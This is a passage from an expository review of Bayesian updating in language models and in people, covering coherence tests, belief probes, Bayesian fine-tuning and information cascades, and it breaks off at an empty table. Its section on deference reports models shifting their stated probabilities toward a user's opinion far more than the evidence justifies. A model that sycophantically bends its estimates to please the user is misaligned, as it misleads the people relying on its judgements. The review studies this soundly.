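A model's stated probabilities should also satisfy simpler rules. A posterior is P(H and E) divided by P(E), so a model that rates "H and E" as more probable than E alone has implied a posterior above 100%. Psychologists call this error the *conjunction fallacy*. The *disjunction fallacy* is rating "H or E" as less probable than one of its parts. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, a task that many people had already done. GPT-5 committed both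 fallacies, but only in the single form, where the combination's probability is inconsistent with that of one part but not both. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite almost always added up to 100%, and overall it was more coherent than the people. The study did not test updating. In the betting test by Filbry and colleagues, other recent models often gave contradictory answers from one conversation to the next.

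### Coherence measured in log-odds

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, measured the probability each model gave to a phrase as the next piece of text, rather than asking the model for a number. They used *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as chatbots. The models wrote no reasoning, so these probabilities correspond to immediate answers.

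The test items came in ten categories, each with at least five classes and 20 pieces of evidence. The classes might be professions, for instance, and the evidence a remark that someone in one of them could make. For every pair of classes, the researchers calculated two updates:

expected update = log of [P(evidence | class 1) / P(evidence | class 2)]

actual update = log-odds of class 1 against class 2 after the evidence − the same log-odds before it

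Under Bayes' rule, the expected and actual updates are equal. Working with pairs of classes avoids listing every possible class, because P(E) cancels. The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between the expected and actual updates over 6,460 comparisons. In the table, each arrow goes from a small model to a large one in the same family.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Updates in the right direction |
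|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 0.14 → 1.6 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.33 | 64% → 68% |
| Pythia (2023) | 0.2 → 12 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.40 | 64% → 74% |
| Falcon 3 (2024) | 1.7 → 10.3 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.35 | 70% → 74% |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 1.2 → 8.0 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.46 | 74% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 (2024) | 3.1 → 14.8 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 | 74% → 76% |

Across all the models tested, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. But the coefficient doesn't measure the size of the updates, so a model that always moved its log-odds half as far as it should would still score 1. The slope, which does measure size, was below 1 for every model. The largest Qwen model had a slope of 0.48, which means that evidence that should multiply the odds by ten multiplies them by about three.

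This resembles the underinference found in people, but the cause is unclear. Imran and colleagues suspect it is related to the evidence phrases being much less probable than the class names. Random error in the measured likelihoods would also flatten the slope. Even the largest models updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing.

The improvement with size may not extend to other measures or to larger models. Fluri and colleagues (2023) measured errors instead of a correlation and found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suggest that an error measure may penalise models for making more confident predictions. In *BayesBench*, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The larger ones were better at inferring a hidden state from accumulating evidence,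 but not reliably better at using that state to predict an outcome.

### When the inconsistent answer is more accurate

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways of having a model take in evidence and measured how far its updates departed from Bayes' rule under each, a distance they call the *information processing gap*. Some methods gave nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the model seemed to follow a rule of thumb it had learned. The rules of thumb often led to better results on practical tasks than exact Bayesian calculation did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities describe the world inaccurately.

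In the negotiation example, suppose the prior of 30% is right, but a new offer is really seven times as likely before a success as before a failure. The model's likelihood ratio of 3 is then wrong and its stated posterior of 75% is right. Replacing the 75% with the 56% calculated from the model's prior and likelihood ratio would make the model less accurate. A gap between the two posteriors is therefore a sign that some number is wrong, but it is no reason to trust the calculated posterior over the stated one.

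### Deference to the user

Researchers call language models' tendency to agree with their users *sycophancy*. They usually test for it by counting how often a model changes its answer after the user gives an opinion. But an opinion can be evidence, so a model that gives it some weight may be updating correctly.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separated the two with a control. They asked models how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether a behaviour was acceptable in a given country. The prompt contained either no opinion, a belief that the outcome would occur held by a person with a common first name, or the same belief held by the user ("I believe"). The models gave each probability directly as a percentage. The table converts the average shifts in log-odds into factors, assuming natural logarithms. A factor of 1 means no shift.

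| Model | Effect of a named person's opinion on the odds | Further effect when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (2024) | × 0.96 | × 3.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | × 0.92 | × 1.87 |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | × 1.30 | × 1.42 |
| Phi-4 14B (2024) | × 1.20 | × 1.22 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | × 1.38 | × 1.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | × 1.09 | × 1.07 |

These factors work like likelihood ratios. GPT-4o mini treated an opinion as weak evidence and gave it nearly the same weight whoever held it. The named person's opinion had almost no effect on the smallest Llama model's probability, but the same opinion from the user raised it from 50% to 76%. Deference is the obvious explanation, although some of the extra weight may be reasonable, because a user who describes a situation may know more about it than a named stranger does. That might justify a factor of 1.1, but hardly one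 of 3.

Atwell and colleagues also elicited priors and likelihoods from the models and calculated the posteriors these implied. Even with no opinion in the prompt, the typical gap (the root mean square error) between the stated and implied posteriors was 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45 for Mistral 7B. Adding the user's opinion widened the gap when the stated posterior was already too high and narrowed it when it was too low. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap grew by about 3 points in the first case and shrank by about 9 in the second.

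Most of that pattern is arithmetic, since raising an estimate makes it worse if it was too high and better if it was too low. The implied posterior also leaves out the opinion, so any weight given to the opinion counts as a departure from that posterior, even if the weight is justified. The comparison between the named person and the user is better evidence of deference.

The wording of the question mattered more than the opinion. When the models were asked how many times out of ten they would predict the outcome, GPT-4o mini's error rose from 20 to 42 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 27 to 50.

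### What a likelihood of zero does

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated an experiment by Cao and colleagues (2019). The model reads about a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, but isn't told who has which job. It estimates the chance that the man is the doctor, is told that the man (or, in other sessions, the woman) recently performed surgery, and estimates again. It also estimates what share of doctors and what share of nurses of that sex perform surgery. GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) each gave 420 responses, in a fixed format that left no room for written reasoning.

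Before the surgery was mentioned, GPT-4o's median estimate of the probability that the man was the doctor was 73%, and Claude's was 67%. In 99% to 100% of responses, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%.

That zero settles the posterior by itself. Suppose the woman performed the surgery, the prior that she is the doctor is 33%, and the model says that 40% of female doctors perform surgery. Then

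posterior = (0.33 × 0.40) / (0.33 × 0.40 + 0.67 × 0) = 1

The numerator and denominator in Bayes' rule are equal, so any prior above zero gives a posterior of 100%, which no ordinary evidence can lower. The 294 people in the original experiment mostly accepted that some nurses perform surgery, so their implied posteriors stayed below 100%, and the posteriors they stated were close to the implied ones.

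Whether the models followed their own stated probabilities depended on the order of the questions. In half of the sessions, the question about the shares of doctors and nurses came first, and Claude then put the posterior at 100% in all 210 responses, as its own estimate of zero required. When the question about shares came last, Claude's median posterior was 95%. GPT-4o also showed a large order effect, and people showed a smaller one.

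The five-point gap is large in terms of odds, because 95% is odds of 19 to 1 and 100% is certainty. Rounding can explain some of it. If "0%" stood for 0.4%, the likelihood ratio would be 100, and the posterior would be about 98% for the woman and 99.5% for the man, both still above 95%. The perfect consistency in the other order is less impressive because the zero was already in the conversation when the model gave its posterior.

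Vitali and Banaji mainly wanted to know how the models would judge someone else who reasoned this way. In a second study, with 840 responses from each model, the models first did a similar task about a pilot and a flight attendant. After some unrelated questions, they read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that "Person X" thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated this statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness. On every scale, the median rating was 2 from GPT-4o and 1 from Claude, compared with 3 to 4 from people. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had themselves used different base rates for men and women in the earlier task.

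But the zero likelihood weakens the charge. If no nurse ever performs surgery, both people are certainly doctors, and Person X is wrong to think the man more likely to be one. If surgery is instead ten times as common among doctors as among nurses, a prior of 67% for the man and 33% for the woman gives posteriors of 95% and 83%, so Person X is right. The charge therefore fits people better than the models, because people gave nurses a share above zero.

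But the zero can't explain all of the condemnation. In a pilot study, both models also harshly judged someone who thought a man carving a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman doing the same, even though many people who carve pigs aren't butchers. Claude gave the lowest possible rating for fairness and justness every time, although a mistake about probability doesn't make someone unjust.

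### The same answer with different evidence behind it

Two posteriors can be equal and still differ in how easily new evidence should change them. Suppose nothing is known at first about how often a coin lands heads, so that every rate is equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, the chance of heads on the next toss is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two tosses gives an estimated 50% chance of heads, and so do 20 heads in 40 tosses. If the next toss is heads, the first estimate rises to 60% and the second only to 51%.

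Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call this firmness the *weight* of a belief and measure it in tosses. They gave language models 64 tosses, either written out one by one or summarised as totals of heads and tails, and then 16 new ones. The weight is

16 × (influence of the old tosses on the answer / influence of the new tosses)

A correct updater gives the old tosses four times the influence of the new ones, so the weight is 64. The totals contain all the relevant information in the full sequence, so the format shouldn't matter. It also shouldn't matter whether the question asks for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the chance of heads on the next one. The table shows results for four of the nine open models tested, when they answered without written reasoning.

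| Model | Next 100 tosses, from sequence | Next 100 tosses, from totals | Next toss, from sequence | Next toss, from totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (2025) | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (2026) | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3 235B (2025) | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 397B (2026) | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

When given totals, some of these models updated far too little and others far too much, and larger models came no closer to 64 than smaller ones. In a more direct test, Li and colleagues picked cases in which a model's estimates from the sequence and from the totals were within two percentage points of each other. In five of the six models, the same 16 new tosses then moved one estimate 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other.

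Written reasoning fixed the problem in Qwen3.8 27B, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3.5 122B. When these models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old totals, added the new tosses and answered from the sum. The 64 tosses then had the effect of 58 to 67 tosses in either format. Li and colleagues conclude that a model without this step keeps no count of its evidence and has to re-estimate it from the text each time.

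Of three commercial models from 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 were close to 64 in both formats, but GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 0.55 to 0.73 times as much weight as the sequence. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before it replies, and none of the three models' replies show how much they calculated first. An AI agent that replaces a long record with a short summary may therefore keep the same estimate but become more or less resistant to new evidence, without any sign of this in its answers.

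### Is a stated probability a belief?

Atwell and colleagues take the most cautious view, describing the probabilities a model states as "behavioral commitments" and assuming nothing about what is inside the model. Someone who relies on the numbers needs them to be consistent with one another, whatever produces them.

The case for calling a model's stated probabilities beliefs is that they predict what else the model says and does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used many different answers from a model to infer one underlying degree of belief for each case. A single stated probability had over 90% of that inferred belief's predictive power in the best models, but much less in weak ones. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, a second model read AI agents' written reasoning and estimated the probability the agents gave to each option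 being part of the best candidate. These estimates agreed well with the candidates the agents then chose. This is weaker support, since one would expect a choice to match the reasoning that accompanies it.

A model's actions may reveal information that its stated probabilities leave out, which would suggest that it doesn't agree with them. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of disease but recommends treatment for only half of them. If the disease turns out to be more common in the treated half, the model can't have based its recommendations on a belief of 30% for every patient. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests for this statistically by comparing a formula that predicts the disease from the stated probability alone with one that also uses the action. If the second predicts better, no rational agent with those stated beliefs could have acted that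 way. The test is strict, and a model could fail it while its stated probabilities remained useful, because even a stated probability of 90% leaves out some of the model's information.

There is also some evidence that models compute better estimates than they state. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied Imran and colleagues' coefficient to models playing games. In the early rounds, estimates read from a model's internal activity followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the probabilities the model stated.

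Much of the disagreement depends on how strictly belief is defined. The strongest models' stated probabilities mostly qualify as beliefs if a belief only has to predict a model's other answers and choices. Many models' immediate answers fail a stricter definition, which also requires a belief to stay the same when the questions are reordered and to respond to new evidence according to how much evidence it is already based on.

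## Training language models to update, and what they compute inside

Bini and colleagues found that telling a language model to be rational barely improves its probability judgements. Further training can improve them a lot. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025, published in *Nature Communications* in January 2026), Qiu, Sha and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule exactly.

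### Inferring a traveller's preferences

In the study's main task, the model acts as a flight-booking assistant for a simulated user. In each of five rounds, it sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and is then told which flight the user chose. The user never states their preferences, so the model has to infer them from the choices.

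Each user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of the four features. A weight of −1 on price, for example, means the user strongly prefers cheap flights. For each flight, the user multiplies the value of each feature by its weight and adds up the results, then picks the flight with the highest total. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible sets of weights, excluding the one where every weight is 0.

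The Bayesian program starts by giving each set of weights a probability of 1/624. A choice has a likelihood of 1 under the sets that would lead to it and 0 under the others, so updating eliminates the sets that don't fit the choice. If 208 sets remain after the first round, each has a probability of 1/208. The program averages the remaining sets and recommends the flight that scores highest with the averaged weights.

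After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistant on 100 new trios of flights, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. The Bayesian program matched the user's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Another method could in principle score higher, because the best flight for the average of the surviving weights isn't always the one the user is most likely to pick. Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model, scored 37% after both the first and last rounds. Gemini 1.5 Pro, also from 2024, rose from 45% to 51%, and people who played the assistant rose from 39% to 47%.

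The models answered immediately, but asking Gemma to reason step by step raised its final score only to 39%. Running thirty rounds instead of five made no difference. None of these models had an extended reasoning phase. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* found that such a phase makes a large difference to how well models combine evidence, so newer models might do much better without special training.

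Part of Gemma's failure was in choosing flights rather than in updating its view of the user. When Qiu and colleagues gave it the Bayesian program's conclusions about the user in words, it still picked the right flight only 38% of the time. When they asked Gemma to rate the user's preferences and had a separate program choose flights from those ratings, the score rose from 37% to 48%, so Gemma had evidently learned something about the user that it failed to use in its own recommendations.

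### Why good guesses can teach more than right answers

Qiu and colleagues trained the models on 6,240 conversations, ten for each user. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user went on to choose. In the other, it gave the same recommendations as the Bayesian program, about 40% of which were wrong. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B was correct after five rounds.

| Task | Untrained | Trained on the true answers | Trained on the Bayesian guesses | For comparison |
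|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% | 81% (Bayesian program) |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% (Bayesian program) |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% (Gemma trained on shopping) |

Training on the Bayesian guesses also worked better for Llama 3.1 8B (75% on flights, against 62%) and Qwen 2.5 7B (68% against 53%).

The Bayesian program is often wrong, but it can teach better than an assistant that is always right because its recommendations follow from what the conversation has revealed. Suppose that after the first round, 60% of the surviving sets of weights favour flight A in the next round, 30% favour B and 10% favour C. The Bayesian program will normally recommend A in every such conversation. The assistant that is always right will recommend A in 60% of them, B in 30% and C in 10%, and the model can't tell from the conversation which it will be. In 40% of these conversations,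 training on that assistant's answers therefore penalises the model for recommending A, even though A was the best guess in all of them.

With unlimited examples, this wouldn't matter. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) explains why. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Like the quadratic scoring rule, it is smallest on average when the model's probabilities match how often each answer follows a given history. Those frequencies are 60%, 30% and 10%, the same as the Bayesian probabilities, so a model that learned them perfectly and picked the most probable flight would also choose A.

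Each round offers three of 3,993 possible flights, so hardly any two of the 6,240 conversations share a history. For each history the model gets only one true answer, which depends partly on chance, whereas the Bayesian program's recommendation depends only on what the conversation has revealed.

A control experiment supports this explanation. Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma on true answers but replaced 40% of them with random wrong ones, and it scored only 45% after five rounds. Random errors make the training answers harder to predict from the conversation, whereas the Bayesian program's answers are easier to predict despite its errors. Giving the program a poor prior did less damage, as Gemma still reached 66% when the program's prior was the opposite of Gemma's own expectations about travellers. However, training on more conversations did not significantly improve results, so a shortage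 of data may not be the whole explanation.

### How far this resembles updating on one signal

The flight task and the cab problem both call for Bayes' rule, but they test different parts of it. In the cab problem, the witness's report favours "Green" without proving it, so the solver has to weigh it against the base rate. In the flight task, a simulated user's choice either rules out a set of weights or leaves it in, so the assistant doesn't have to judge how reliable the choice is. All users are also equally likely at the start, so an assistant that ignored the base rate would do no worse in the first round. From the second round on, ignoring the prior would mean forgetting the earlier choices, which is closer to the bead experiments than to the cab problem.

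The flight task is harder in another way: it states no likelihoods, so the model has to work out from the times and prices which preferences would lead to each choice. But as in the button game, the model only has to make a choice, not give a probability.

Real travellers, like the witness, are fallible. When 500 people stated their preferences and then chose flights, their choices matched their stated preferences only about 60% of the time. If the other 40% divides evenly between the two remaining flights, a choice has a likelihood ratio of 60/20 = 3 in favour of preferences that fit it over preferences that don't. The Bayesian program treats this ratio as infinite, so a single careless choice can permanently eliminate the right set of weights. When simulated users chose at random between 10% and 60% of the time, the Gemma model trained on the program's guesses was more accurate than the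 program. The program's likelihoods were wrong for these users, so the result doesn't show that Gemma outperformed Bayes' rule.

Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), who co-wrote the study, write in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that the results suggest models can "internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference". The transfer to shopping is impressive, because nobody had written down a Bayesian solution for real products. But the hotel and shopping tasks, like the flight task, require inferring a preference from a series of choices, so they don't show that a model trained on flights would be better at weighing a witness who is right 80% of the time against a 15% base rate.

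### Small networks that match the exact posterior

Agarwal and colleagues tested how close a network can get to the right posterior when that is all it is trained to do. They used *transformers*, the type of neural network behind most current language models, with only 2 to 3 million parameters. They trained each network from scratch on one kind of problem, using new problems each time, with far too many variations to memorise.

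In one problem, a random code pairs each of 20 inputs with a different output. After 16 pairs, four outputs remain, and each has a 25% chance of being next, which amounts to 2 bits of uncertainty. Agarwal and colleagues compared the network's uncertainty with the correct value at every step and found an average error below 0.01 bits. A plain feedforward network of the same size was off by 1.85 bits.

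A second problem is closer to updating on a signal of stated reliability. A hidden state moves among five possibilities and produces a symbol at each step. The sequence begins by listing the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state and of each state producing each symbol. After every symbol, the correct calculation multiplies each state's current probability by the likelihood of that symbol, then accounts for the next move. The transformer's average error was under 0.0001 bits on sequences of the length it had trained on, and 0.03 bits on sequences two and a half times as long. This suggests it had learned a procedure that works at any step, though not perfectly.

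Two forecasts can be equally uncertain and still disagree, as when one gives A 80% and B 20% and the other gives the reverse. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared the full sets of probabilities in both problems, and these were nearly identical too. The ability isn't unique to transformers. In a separate comparison on the hidden-state problem, Mamba, a network of another design, had about half the transformer's error.

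These results show that a transformer can very closely approximate an exact posterior, but each network was trained on millions of examples of one narrow type of problem. In the code problem, every code was equally likely at the start, so the test couldn't show whether the network would respond to a different base rate. Large language models learn from ordinary text and do less well. *Everything Is Prediction* reports that they only partly pass tests of Bayesian consistency, because the order of the examples in a prompt can change their predictions.

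A system can compute and report the correct Bayesian posterior without using it to answer new questions. Wu describes a small case in which a hidden switch is on or off, and every correct answer is reversed when it is on. One example reveals the switch's position, so two systems that follow Bayes' rule have identical posteriors at every step, and both become certain of the position and report it correctly. One system uses this posterior to answer new questions, but the other always answers as if the switch were off, so it is wrong whenever the switch is on.

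Wu also points out that a match in predictions doesn't mean the training itself was Bayesian updating, which would assign a probability to every possible setting of the network's parameters. Agarwal and colleagues claim only that the trained network's predictions are the ones Bayes' rule would give.

### Beliefs inside the flight models

Wu's two systems differ in whether the posterior affects what they do. Researchers can test this in a real model by changing its internal state, as Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) did in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, using the versions of Gemma 2 9B that Qiu and colleagues had trained. After five rounds, the version trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Bayesian program's recommendation 84% of the time, and the version trained on true answers 69% of the time. Rearranging the earlier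 rounds made no significant difference to either. When the Bayes-trained version disagreed with the program, it tended to favour the program's second choice, while the answer-trained version's errors were spread more evenly.

Tsvilodub and colleagues used linear probes to test whether the models held anything like a prior and a posterior. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network. Researchers fit the weights so that the sum predicts some quantity, such as the probability that the user likes cheap flights. If the probe works on new conversations, the network contains that information in an easily readable form, though the network may not use it.

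The prior here is the Bayesian program's belief after four rounds, and the posterior is its belief after the fifth. Both became readable to probes in the middle layers, around 15 to 25 of 42. On the divergence measure used in ProteinWorld, where zero is perfect, the Bayes-trained version scored 0.25 for the prior and 0.35 for the posterior, and the answer-trained version scored 0.40 and 0.45. Treating all five weights as equally likely would have scored between 0.62 and 0.77 for the prior, depending on the feature, and the untrained model did little better. The probes therefore seem to have detected information that training added.

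Tsvilodub and colleagues then altered the beliefs. They averaged the model's internal state over the 500 conversations in which the Bayesian program was surest that, say, the user liked cheap flights. They blended this average into the model's state during a new conversation, across eight layers and 33 tokens. The model's recommendation should then change exactly when the new belief would change the Bayesian program's. The score averages the model's success rate in the cases that should change and its success rate in those that should not, so a model that never reacted would get 50%.

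| Test | Bayes-trained | Answer-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian program | 84% | 69% |
| Agreement when a separate program chooses, using the beliefs the probe reads | 86% | 78% |
| Correct response to an inserted belief from the same model | 77% | 52% |
| Correct response to an inserted belief from the other model | 61% | 61% |

The Bayes-trained version responded fairly well to the inserted beliefs, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. The answer-trained version hardly responded, so it looks somewhat like Wu's second system. The second row of the table supports this, because a separate program makes noticeably better recommendations from the answer-trained version's beliefs than the model itself does. This narrows the gap between the versions from 15 points to 8, so roughly half of the Bayes-trained version's advantage seems to come from better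 beliefs and half from better use of them.

The evidence from inserted beliefs is weaker for the answer-trained version, because the researchers chose the layers and tokens to suit the Bayes-trained version, and the answer-trained one may use its beliefs elsewhere. The swaps are also hard to interpret. The answer-trained version's score could have risen from 52% to 61% because the Bayes-trained version's beliefs were better. But two separately trained models may also store the same belief in slightly different forms, which would lower either model's score when it received a belief from the other.

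The Bayes-trained version doesn't seem to keep a running posterior and revise it after each round. Tsvilodub and colleagues restricted which parts of the conversation could influence which others. Agreement with the Bayesian program fell from 84% to 56% when information could pass only from one round to the next, and to 68% when the model could only gather the evidence from all rounds at once. Neither route alone is enough to reach 84%, but the second is closer to what the model does. This fits Li and colleagues' conclusion that models answering without written reasoning re-estimate from the text each time.

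### Models that update like people, on request

Sometimes researchers want a model to make human errors. For example, a lawyer who practises only on a perfectly rational simulated judge may be unprepared for a real one. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models a formula for updating and asked them to follow it while judging trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court.

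Besides Bayes' rule and Grether's formula, the rules included a mixture:

belief = χ × reference belief + (1 − χ) × Bayesian posterior

When χ is 0, the formula is Bayes' rule, and when χ is 1, the evidence has no effect. If the reference belief is the prior, the formula describes a conservative person, who updates too little. In another rule, *motivated updating*, the person chooses χ by weighing accuracy against staying close to a favoured belief.

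The models read the evidence in three parts, starting with either the least or the most incriminating. The table gives the share of defendants they convicted after the first part. The first figure is for starting with the least incriminating evidence and the second for starting with the most.

| Model | Bayes' rule | Mixture | Grether's formula with overinference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 22%, 87% | 3%, 26% | 40%, 88% |
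| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 45%, 87% | 5%, 37% | 58%, 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 24%, 85% | 5%, 47% | 59%, 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 31%, 47% | 9%, 41% | 54%, 74% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that large models can follow such rules but small ones can't reliably. Under Bayes' rule, the strength of the evidence made a difference of 65 points for GPT-5 but only 16 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Conviction rates are a loose test, however. Overinference should push a belief further in whichever direction the evidence points, towards innocence as well as guilt, but in the table the instruction to overinfer raised convictions in every case. That would fit overinference if even the least incriminating evidence mostly pointed to guilt, but the models may also have taken the instruction as a reason to convict more people. The large models also didn't fully follow Bayes' rule when told to. Cheng and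 colleagues report that the order of the evidence still mattered and that strong early evidence had too much influence, which is the opposite of the mistake people made in the bead experiments.

Training helped the small models. Cheng and colleagues rewarded them for stating a probability close to the one the formula gives, using several rules and many settings of each. They then tested the models with settings outside the training range.

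| Model | Average error before training | Average error after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 24 points | 18 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) | 27 points | 17 points |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 28 points | 23 points |

In another version, the models were trained only on Grether's formula and tested on other rules. They improved most on Bayes' rule, which is a special case of Grether's formula, and least on motivated updating.

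An error of 17 points is still large, but some of it may come from how the small models judged the evidence rather than from the updating rule. The correct probabilities depended on Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of how strong each piece of evidence was. The small models saw only the testimony and had to judge its strength themselves, so part of what they learned may have been to judge it as Gemini does.

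Cheng and colleagues also fitted Grether's two exponents to the real verdicts of each court session. The stronger models matched those verdicts about 5% to 9% more often when the prompt included these exponents than when it described the judge as a character. That comparison may favour the exponents, since they were fitted to the judges' own verdicts.

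## A private signal against the choices of others

In most of the experiments described so far, the experimenter stated the prior. In daily life people often have to infer it from what others do, which economists call *social learning*. Someone choosing between a full restaurant and an empty one can see where other diners went, but not what each of them had heard about the food.

Suppose A and B are equally likely to be true, and each person privately gets a signal that is right two times in three. People guess in turn, and everyone hears the earlier guesses. The first person has only her signal, so her guess reveals it. Say she guesses A. If the second person also has an A signal, he guesses A. If he has a B signal, the evidence is balanced, and we assume he follows his own signal. So his guess reveals his signal too.

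Now the third person hears two guesses of A and gets a B signal. Each signal has a likelihood ratio of 2, so the odds in favour of A are

2 × 2 × 1/2 = 2

or 2:1, a probability of 67%. She should ignore her signal and guess A. She would also have guessed A with an A signal, so her guess tells the fourth person nothing. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. Bikhchandani and colleagues define an *information cascade* as a situation in which people do best to choose an action that doesn't depend on their private information.

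*Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the general condition for following a private signal. If q is the signal's accuracy and b is the probability of A given only the earlier choices, a person should follow her signal as long as b lies between 1 − q and q, and ignore it otherwise. After two guesses of A, b is 80%, which is above the signal's accuracy of 67%, so she should ignore her signal.

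A cascade can be wrong. The first two signals are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise the two guesses cancel, and the third person is in the same position as the first. Wrong cascades are therefore a quarter as common as right ones, so one cascade in five is wrong, however many people join it. If people announced their signals instead of their guesses, a large group would almost certainly reach the right answer.

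The odds from the earlier guesses also stay at 4:1 whether two people or ten have guessed A. Someone who mistook ten guesses for ten independent signals would put the odds at 1,024:1. A correct updater knows that the crowd's opinion rests on only two signals. One public report in favour of B, from a source that is right 80% of the time, would bring the odds back to 1:1, and the next person would again follow her own signal. Without such a report, as *A Bayesian model of information cascades* (2021) notes, a cascade in this simple model lasts forever, even if it is wrong.

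Groups can also lose information when people share their beliefs and not just their choices. In a model by Piccione and Rubinstein, each newcomer to a society gets a private signal about whether A or B is true, hears one member's belief, and averages that belief with the probability implied by the signal. If signals are right two times in three, members' beliefs in A settle into a spread between 33% and 67%. When A is true, a third of the members still think B is more likely. If the members were Bayesian, a society in which everyone is certain of the truth would be stable.

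### Cascades in the laboratory

In 1997 Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory with paid participants. *Information Cascades on Arbitrary Topologies* (2016) describes their urn, which held either two red marbles and one blue or two blue and one red. Each participant privately saw one marble and then publicly guessed whether the urn was mostly red or mostly blue. Cascades formed in most rounds where it was rational to follow the early guesses, so people can evidently set their own signal aside.

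Their sequences were short, however. In 2007 Jacob Goeree and colleagues reported an experiment with much longer ones, in which cascades kept collapsing and forming again. When a new cascade favoured the other option, the switch was more often from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Goeree and colleagues explained this with a model in which people sometimes choose the worse option by mistake. The model fitted better when they added base-rate neglect, which made the group learn slightly faster. A person who favours her own signal is more likely to guess wrong, but her guess gives later people information that a follower's guess would not.

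Georg Weizsäcker pooled the data from 13 such experiments in 2010. For each situation, he used the actual results to work out how often a participant's own signal was wrong, so his figures took account of other people's mistakes. When participants would have earned more by going against their own signal, they still followed it more than half the time. The average participant went against it only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2:1, though odds above 1:1 should have been enough. The third person in the example above faces odds of exactly 2:1.

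### Neglect of the prior, or doubt about other people

Base-rate neglect could explain this reluctance. The earlier guesses give odds of 4, which the third person raises to the power α in Grether's formula. If she gives her own signal full weight, she follows it whenever α is below one half. The average weights that Benjamin found in paid experiments, 0.43 for the prior and 0.86 for a single ball, would leave her exactly undecided, so average neglect is about enough to stop a cascade from starting.

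She may also have good reason to doubt the others. Suppose everyone before her guesses at random with probability r and otherwise follows their signal. Each earlier guess is then right with probability

(1 − r) × 2/3 + r × 1/2

If r is 30% and she has a B signal after two guesses of A, the probability of A is 56%, so she should still guess A, though she gains much less from it. She should follow her own signal only if r is above about 49%, and few people would think their fellow participants that careless.

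Weizsäcker's results count against accurate doubt about others' choices as the explanation, because the odds he calculated already included the mistakes people made. The results do not rule out exaggerated doubt, because someone who overestimates how often others guess at random will behave much like someone who underweights the prior.

An experiment by De Filippis, Guarino, Jehiel and Kitagawa (2021) better separates trust in another person's prediction from the weight people give their own signal. The second person in a sequence made one prediction after seeing the first person's prediction, and another after getting a private signal. Her first answer shows the trust, and the change between her answers shows the weight. Participants gave their signal nearly the right weight when it confirmed their first answer, but too much when it contradicted that answer.

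Suppose someone is 70% sure of A after seeing another person's prediction, and then gets a signal that is right 70% of the time.

| Way of updating | Answer after an A signal | Answer after a B signal |
|---|---|---|
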